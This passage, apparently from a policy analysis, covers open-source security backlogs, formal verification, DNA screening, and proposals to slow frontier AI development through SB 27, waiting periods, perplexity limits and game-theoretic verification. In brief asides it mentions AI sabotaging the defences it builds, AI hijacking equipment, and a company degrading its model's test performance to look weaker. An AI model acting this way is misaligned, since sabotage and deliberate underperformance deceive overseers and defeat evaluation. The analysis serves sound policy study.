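Open-source projects are short of people to handle security reports, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a scanner that Anthropic launched in October, which lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work to volunteers. When VulnCheck counted, the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 45 reports he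 had received. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, most other projects should get more useful reports, but few have anyone as experienced to assess them.

### After the patch

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw's details secret for a few weeks protects users less than it used to.

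*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers took an average of three days to exploit a serious flaw after its disclosure. The average covers 43 flaws that attackers exploited in the third quarter of 2026, but attackers never target most flaws. Using data from February, the credit-rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit was 87 days.

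If half of the remaining vulnerable organisations installed a patch every 87 days, 98% would still be exposed after three days, 38% after four months and 18% after seven months. The most capable models have an estimated lead of four to seven months over downloadable ones, so even if a fix were ready on the first day, a large minority of organisations would still be vulnerable when anyone could download similar hacking ability.

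This has not yet led to a wave of AI attacks. AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, and people still chose the targets. Moody's expects the remaining barriers, mainly high computing costs and restricted access to the best models, to be temporary.

### Software that comes with a proof

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. Programmers write a specification, which states exactly what the software must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof. This partly answers the worry that AI might sabotage the defences it builds.

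Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British agency ARIA, tries to extend this approach to AI that controls physical systems, such as a power grid. Its basic design requires a mathematical model of the system and a specification of acceptable outcomes. The AI produces a plan for running the system and a proof that the outcome will be acceptable if the model is accurate. A checker approves the plan only if the proof is valid. The programme has £59 million in funding, and Ammann helps to manage it.

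Proving things about software used to take too much work for most purposes. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. AI is quickly changing this. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote in 11 days. A month later, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

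These results show that AI can write enormous proofs that pass the checker, but not that it can decide what to prove. Mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what both theorems say, while nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a hospital to be safe.

Engineers could prove that a drug pump's software never exceeds the dose a nurse has entered. The proof would not help if the nurse entered the wrong dose, if a sensor failed in a way the engineers' model left out, or if the patient had an allergy that nobody had recorded. A larger specification could cover some of these cases, but someone would have to think of them first. An AI could satisfy every line of the specification and still cause harm in a way those lines don't cover.

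Proofs are therefore most promising for small, critical pieces of software with a precise job. "Accept a certificate only if its signature is valid" is nearly a specification already, and proving that the code meets it could have ruled out the flaw in wolfSSL. Securing a few hundred such components would protect many systems that nobody could specify as a whole.

### DNA orders and early warnings

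Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. Screening works even if an AI has already told the customer exactly how to make a weapon, because the customer still needs the DNA.

Many of the largest DNA suppliers screen their orders, but this protects less than their market share suggests. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split the order between several companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. AI can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that such designs could get past screening software. They helped suppliers improve the software, but some designs still got through.

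If prevention fails, detecting an outbreak early can save a lot of time. When infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner has 1/32 as many cases. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage without waiting for patients to fall ill and doctors to recognise a pattern.

Buterin imagines such defences stopping a pandemic in 2042. Clean indoor air has already reduced transmission, pocket testers can recognise the new virus within a day or so, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay home when their tester alerts them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and ventilation halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut the infections they cause by 60%, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96. Each case leads to fewer than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown or a vaccine.

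Cleaning the air in buildings also works against viruses that nobody has identified, which makes it one of the better defences against pathogens that AI might design. But people would first have to install the equipment in millions of buildings.

### Who pays

Most of these defences benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free software, and fixing it properly would cost $50,000 and save each of them $50. The repair is worth ten times its cost, but no single company has a reason to fund it.

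So far, much of the money has come from AI companies. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, which helps find flaws but doesn't pay volunteers to repair them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company says it will gradually shift its support toward fixing flaws and getting the patches installed. It is reasonable for the companies whose products create the problem to pay, but funding that depends on their goodwill could disappear in a bad year. In *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, asks policymakers for sustained investment instead of a burst of repairs after each scare.

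Buterin would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security, including those that never buy AI. It would work less well for a small hospital that can't afford better security or the damages. Lenders may apply some of the same pressure, since Moody's now treats slow software patching as a credit risk.

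Private investors will fund defences that they can sell, such as security software. They have much less reason to fund sewage monitoring or cleaner air in public buildings, so governments or coalitions of the kind Ammann proposes will probably have to pay for those.

### Deployment times and takeoff

How much of this is feasible depends on how long takeoff lasts. The last two rows are rough estimates.

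| Defence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Write a patch for a serious flaw | 2 weeks on average |
| Get half of exposed organisations to install it | 3 months |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine, as for Covid-19 | 11 months |
| Patch the open-source flaws that Anthropic has already reported, at the autumn's pace | 3 years |
| Put proofs behind the most critical software | several years, perhaps much less with AI |
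| Improve the air in most existing buildings | 10 years or more |

The three-year figure comes from dividing the 4,458 unpatched reports by about 26 patches a week. It could easily be too high, because some of those reports are recent or mistaken and maintainers may speed up. But AI is also still finding new flaws, which add to the backlog.

If AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, there is time for about four rounds of patching and little else beyond work already under way. The most useful steps would be routine ones, such as turning on automatic updates, adding a second check to large payments, stockpiling masks and getting the remaining DNA suppliers to screen. If ronbodkin's slower variant is right and such AI arrives in early 2029, maintainers could clear much of the backlog and engineers could use proofs to secure some critical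 software. There would be time to refit buildings only if the takeoff ran well into the 2030s.

AI will shorten some of these times. It can already write many patches and proofs, so the delays will increasingly come from people who have to review, approve and install things. Governments and companies can reduce those delays now, for example by agreeing in advance who may approve an emergency update. This would help at any speed of takeoff.

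## Proposals and models for slowing AI development

Many of the defences society needs would take longer to build than a fast takeoff would last. People could gain time by deliberately slowing takeoff. Pacing means limiting how fast AI's abilities grow, while a pause stops their growth for a time.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted governments to prepare a way to slow development, but not to use it yet. They turned to a government because company leaders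 increasingly thought that a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Officials had already held back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But blocking a release does little to slow a takeoff inside a laboratory, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

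### What the proposals would limit

Several groups have since proposed specific ways to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines American legislation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. California's legislature received a bill, SB 27, on 8 December. The oldest of these proposals is a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

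| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What starts and ends a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 open letter | Building superintelligence at all | Governments | Starts at once and ends when scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Plan A | All frontier development | The US and Chinese governments | Starts when AI matches top human experts and ends on an agreed date |
| Amodei's outline | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | US law, with outside evaluators | Each such model starts a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
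| Altman and Brockman's limits | How capable AI may become | AI companies, by agreement | Starts at an agreed level of ability and ends when companies show adequate safeguards |
| SB 27 | The share of compute that goes to AI research, and the use of new models in it | California | The cap applies all the time, and each new model starts a further wait |

A delay that ends on a date is easy to plan around, but the date may arrive before anyone knows how to control the next system. A delay that ends when companies meet a safety standard avoids this problem, but someone has to judge whether they have met it, and the delay could last indefinitely.

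Christiano, whose risk estimates depend heavily on the speed of development, has also called for a pause. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, wants its benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. Both want AI companies to go slower than they could, so they disagree mainly about whether a slower pace would leave enough time to fix problems before the next system arrives.

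Britain's proposal is much less specific. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures would help governments run a pacing agreement, but the announcement doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

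### Plan A and its dates

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. AI keeps improving under tight restrictions until it matches top human experts in 2035. Development then pauses until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind Plan A thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

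*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises how the two countries would check on each other during the pause. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and audit the data centres. Companies would train models only in the audited centres, and researchers would work openly.

Life under Plan A would still change very quickly. The AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. The plan delays superintelligence but lets people use the weaker AI they already have to transform the economy.

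The scenario's dates now look late. By the group's own November forecasts, AI may well outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, at least a year before the two governments in the scenario sign an agreement. They could sign earlier, but they would then have much less time to design inspections and train inspectors.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, in which the government's main power was to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. A speed limit such as a required wait before a new model can be used to help build its successor would regulate development inside the laboratory,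 where the feedback loop occurs.

Research doesn't stop during the wait, because the company can go on using its older models. How much the wait slows progress therefore depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose AI does all the research and its quality *A* would otherwise grow at a rate of *rA*. If researchers may use only the AI of τ months ago, the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *r* · *A*(*t* − τ).

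*A* still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate *s*, where *s* = *r* · e^(−*s*τ). The table gives the resulting doubling times.

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 6 months | 7.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 3 months | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.4 months |

A 90-day wait makes each doubling take only a sixth longer if AI is doubling every year, but more than twice as long if it is doubling every month. The wait therefore slows a company little while progress is moderate and most during an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, AI would improve about 4,000-fold in a year without the wait and about 33-fold with it, which would still be extremely fast.

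The effect would be smaller today than in any of these rows, because people still do much of the research. Companies could also weaken the rule by releasing many small updates, none of which counts as "much stronger" than the last, so a law would have to define "much stronger" relative to the newest model that has completed its wait.

### A limit measured in perplexity

Altman and Brockman's limits need a measure of how capable AI is. They suggest one that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November when he published the company's record of pretraining loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

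Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on something concrete they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the period since February 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Companies that want to agree on a limit in this range may therefore have very little time.

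A limit on the compute used in a training run allows increasingly strong models as algorithms improve, while a limit on perplexity also accounts for those improvements. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this makes perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, but is not sure it is the right one for pacing.

Kaplan objects that loss covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But o1 had much more reinforcement learning, and it scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. If companies limited only loss, they could keep making their models stronger through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements", so the objection applies more to using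 loss alone than to his full proposal.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures loss on its own private code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and reports a loss of 0.90 per piece. The other divides it into 1,250 and reports 0.72, so its model looks far closer to a limit of 0.70.

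Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve this. But if the text were public, companies could train on it, and a company that wanted to look weaker could make its model predict the text badly. An outside evaluator would have to keep the text secret and run the test on the model the company really uses. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply calls for evaluators inside the companies.

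OpenAI has shown that a company can pause on its own for a while. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Voluntary pauses tend to be short because a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors.

### State laws and California's SB 27

Three American states already regulate the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

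| State | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

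None of these three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI. A company could double the speed of its research every month and comply with all of them if it published its plans and reported incidents. Those reports would still help a future regulator decide when to slow companies down.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the pace of AI development. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From 1 April 2027, these developers could use only a fixed percentage of their compute for that research. They would also have to wait for a fixed time after finishing a new model before using it to automate AI research, though they could sell it to customers in the meantime. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

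Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the two rules work well together because the cap slows a company immediately, while the wait slows it most after AI has taken over the research. The AI Futures Project had proposed both methods for American regulation in August. It also suggested having outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and having the government set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues have advised one of the bill's sponsors and would like the bill to pass. They think it might gain about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

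Their main concern is that both rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, a model just below the threshold next year will match one that takes 10^26 operations today. A wait of several months might then achieve little, since a new small model could be better than the older, larger ones that the company may still use.

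The start date is the other big problem. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, one month after the rules would begin. Independent checks of how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028. Until then, the regulator could not audit them, and companies could choose whichever counting method made their research share look smallest. They could also let a start-up do the research with their newest model, then buy or copy the results.

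### The race as a game

A rule in one state or country can't stop a rival abroad. The economist Li Gan models this problem as a game between two countries, each of which either pauses or keeps advancing. Each country gets 1 for surviving, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

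If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each can expect 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1. A country that advances alone can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. In each cell of the table, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing AI no matter what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause to racing.

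Verification changes this by making a secret advance risky. Suppose that A catches B in time with probability *q* and then resumes its own development. B gets 1 if A catches it and 3.2 if A doesn't, so it does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

1 · *q* + 3.2 · (1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. Inspectors who miss two out of three violations can therefore be good enough to make cheating unprofitable.

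Three things can still go wrong:

- Inspections cost money. Gan assumes that a 32% chance of detection within a year costs each country 0.86. That is acceptable because a joint pause gains each of them 1.5 compared with a race, but a cost above 1.5 would not be.
- A has to be willing to resume the race after catching B. With these numbers it is, because racing gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0.6.
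- If each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race. Verification makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

A detection rate of 32% removes the profit from cheating, but a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. To cut this to 10%, the other side would need about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2 by Gan's figures, which is more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A country that fears a single successful violation would need much cheaper inspections or some other protection.

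### Using a model and training a stronger one

Gan combines this game with a model of takeoff. In the model, takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the gain in ability takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because better AI speeds up the research.

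Two kinds of danger arise along the way. Having a model of a given ability in use is dangerous for as long as people use it, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave. This second danger, step hazard, depends on how much stronger the new model is. If *F* is ability and *S* is knowledge about safety, the danger at any moment is

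[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is the danger from using the model, and the second is the danger from moving to a better one. A pause removes only the second, while safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts them to about 36% of what they would have been.

Delay can therefore increase the risk of a single step and still reduce the risk of the whole takeoff. Suppose using today's model carries a risk of 1% a month, and each step to a stronger model carries 6%. (These numbers are invented, and adding them is accurate enough here.) If developers wait a year before the next step, using today's model adds about 7.5%, even as safety research makes it less dangerous, but the risk of the step falls to 2.1%. The total is 9.6%, which is higher than the 6% from taking the step at once. But if five such steps lie ahead,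 waiting cuts their combined risk from 30% to about 11%, or about 18% with the 7.5% from the wait included.

In Gan's baseline, a full-speed takeoff by one country has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the absolute risks. Gan then adds a rival country that is six months behind and doesn't slow down. The next table shows the risk to the world under different policies in the leading country. The middle column assumes that the danger ends when the leading country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the rival's. The last column assumes that the rival completes its takeoff too.

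| Policy in the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| A ceiling on the danger in any one month | 97% | 99% |
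| A wait before new models may help with research | 87% | 97% |

The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how companies use their compute during it. Moving research compute into safety reduces the risk to 29%, while using all their compute to serve customers does little to reduce it.

The bottom row shows a problem for Amodei's outline and for SB 27. The wait reduces the risk from 75% to 68% if nobody else is racing, but raises it from 80% to 87% if there is a rival. This is because the wait slows a company most near the end, which is also why it works well against an intelligence explosion. The leader spends longer in the second half of the gain in ability, where three quarters of the danger lies, and the rival has time to catch up and add its own danger. But this result depends on the assumption in the middle column. If the rival's takeoff would run to completion anyway, the wait slightly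 reduces the risk.

Limiting research compute throughout does better than the wait in both columns of the table. However, the limit is paired there with five times the usual share of compute for safety, and Gan attributes much of the benefit to that. SB 27 would let a California agency set a minimum for safety compute from July 2027. If Gan is right, that minimum could matter as much as the cap.

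### How growing compute wears out an agreement

In Gan's baseline, a rival six months behind needs about 12 months to overtake a leader that stops. This is because 81% of the rival's progress comes from copying or learning from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has about 12 months to detect a secret advance by the rival and respond.

This window shrinks if both countries pause AI development but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret project that begins a year into the pause therefore starts from the same AI as one that begins when the pause does, but has four times as much compute, so it catches up sooner. Inspectors still need a 32% chance of detecting it but have less time, so they have to inspect more often, which costs more.

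| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing gives each country a payoff of 1. After month 18.9, cooperation gives each less than 1, so neither would choose to maintain the agreement. Nothing visible has changed by then, since neither country has cheated and the leader's AI is as far ahead as it was on the first day.

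Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a lot.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
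| The rival has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | The agreement never starts |

Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the baseline agreement. The pause would need cheap inspections, a limit on new chips or a rule that makes inspections stricter as compute grows.

The 18.9-month figure is much less reliable than the reason for the decline. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of inspections is also illustrative. The game also assumes that a rival's lead is decisive once it overtakes the leader's paused AI. In the baseline simulation, the leader would still finish its takeoff first after restarting on schedule, so this assumption holds only if the rival's temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

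The threat to race if the other country cheats is also less credible when racing is most dangerous. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80% from Gan's own takeoff model, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than add to the danger by racing, so the threat would not deter the rival. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible again after about six months, but the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. Two governments that believe a race would probably kill everyone would need some other response to cheating, such as sanctions.

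### A coalition with declared thresholds

Countries without a leading AI company have no frontier project to pause, but they could try to deter others. One proposal is for a European-led coalition to declare in advance which steps toward superintelligence it would act to prevent. Clear thresholds could help, since a government is less likely to cross one by accident if it knows where it is and how the coalition would respond.

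The coalition would face the same credibility problem as Gan's two countries. It would have to be willing to carry out its threat even when doing so hurt its own members, and the country it wanted to deter might be an ally that supplied its weapons, chips and cloud computing. A threat of trade restrictions would be easier to believe than a threat of attack, but the restrictions might work too slowly against a takeoff that lasted a few months.

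Declared thresholds could also start a conflict. A country close to a threshold has a reason to cross it quickly, before the coalition can act, or to hide its progress, which makes false alarms more likely. If the coalition had a 2% chance each month of wrongly concluding that someone had crossed a threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years would be 52%. A severe, automatic response would probably cause the kind of crisis the coalition was trying to prevent, while a response that leaves time for inspections and talks also gives that time to a real violator.

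### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were not well received outside Anthropic.

The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies often benefit from expensive rules. An audit that costs $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. SB 27 largely avoids this problem by exempting developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Slowing only the leaders also helps their competitors, who can keep learning from them. The risk of capture is greater if the companies design the test, as they would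 if each measured perplexity on its own code. It is also greater if newcomers need permission from a regulator that the established companies advise.

The objection about China is that if the US slows down and China doesn't, China will take the lead. In Gan's baseline, the leader can stop completely for 12 months before the rival overtakes it. If it slows down instead, it has to use at least about 0.85% of its compute for research to stay ahead until the end, compared with 50% at full speed. This suggests there is some room to slow down without an agreement, though at that minimum the rival has almost caught up by the end and the leader has no time left to respond to anything.

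Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Better security could also gain time. Halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader lengthens the 12 months to about 15, and slowing the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens them to 13.5. American companies can partly control how fast the rival learns from them by protecting their models and research from theft. Better security is one of the easiest measures to justify because it is useful whether or not China ever agrees to a pause.

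### Stockpiled compute

A pause could make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies keep buying chips while they aren't allowed to use them for research, they will have far more chips to put into research when the pause ends. Christiano made a similar point about people who hold back from automating AI research and then start all at once.

Gan's growth equation can show how large this effect might be if everyone pauses at the start of the takeoff, compute keeps doubling every six months, and companies then restart at full speed.

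| Length of the pause | Growth in compute | Length of the takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 1 month |

In this calculation, a five-year pause shortens an 18-month takeoff to one month. The calculation leaves out ideas that researchers might have during the pause and save for later, which would shorten the takeoff further, and the time that training runs take, which would lengthen it.

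People would know more about safety after a pause, and that could easily be worth more than a slow takeoff. In Gan's model, a joint two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends once the first country completes its takeoff, even though the takeoff after the pause is much faster. If the rival's takeoff also runs to completion, the chance is still 79% with the pause.

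Governments could avoid most of the jump by limiting how many chips companies may install, or by raising the permitted research share in small steps after the pause. A chip limit would also keep the agreement between the two countries from weakening over time. But because the same chips serve customers, a chip limit would hurt everyone who uses AI for ordinary work, and governments would have to resist pressure from the whole economy as well as from AI companies.

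A waiting period has less of this problem. Research continues throughout, using AI that is only two or three months old, so no large gap builds up between what companies can do and what they are allowed to do.

### Who may proceed

Any limit that allows some people to continue developing AI gives them power over everyone else, which again raises the trade-off between erosion and domination. If a government licenses three companies to build AI above a certain level, no one else can legally catch up, and the government can threaten to withdraw the licence of a company that refuses its orders.

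A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that Plan A underestimates this. If politicians came to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous, they would be unlikely to leave it to private companies. The United States could take control of the companies using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry. An agreement between the United States and China might then leave their two governments in charge of all the world's most powerful AI.

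Outside evaluators with the right to publish would make it harder for a licensed company or a government to hide what it was doing. The same rules can also apply to everyone, with any developer allowed to proceed after meeting a published standard. But the standard might be so expensive that only the existing leaders could meet it.

Companies normally use their best models internally before anyone else gets them, so an internal lead can grow unseen. Under SB 27's waiting period, a company could sell a new model to the public immediately but would have to wait before using it for its own research. Customers, competitors and critics would then have access to the model before it could help build the next one, unless the company chose not to release it.

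A law can also be written to expire unless legislators vote to renew it, so that emergency powers don't become permanent by default. But companies and foreign governments would know when the restraint was due to end, and could stockpile chips for that date.
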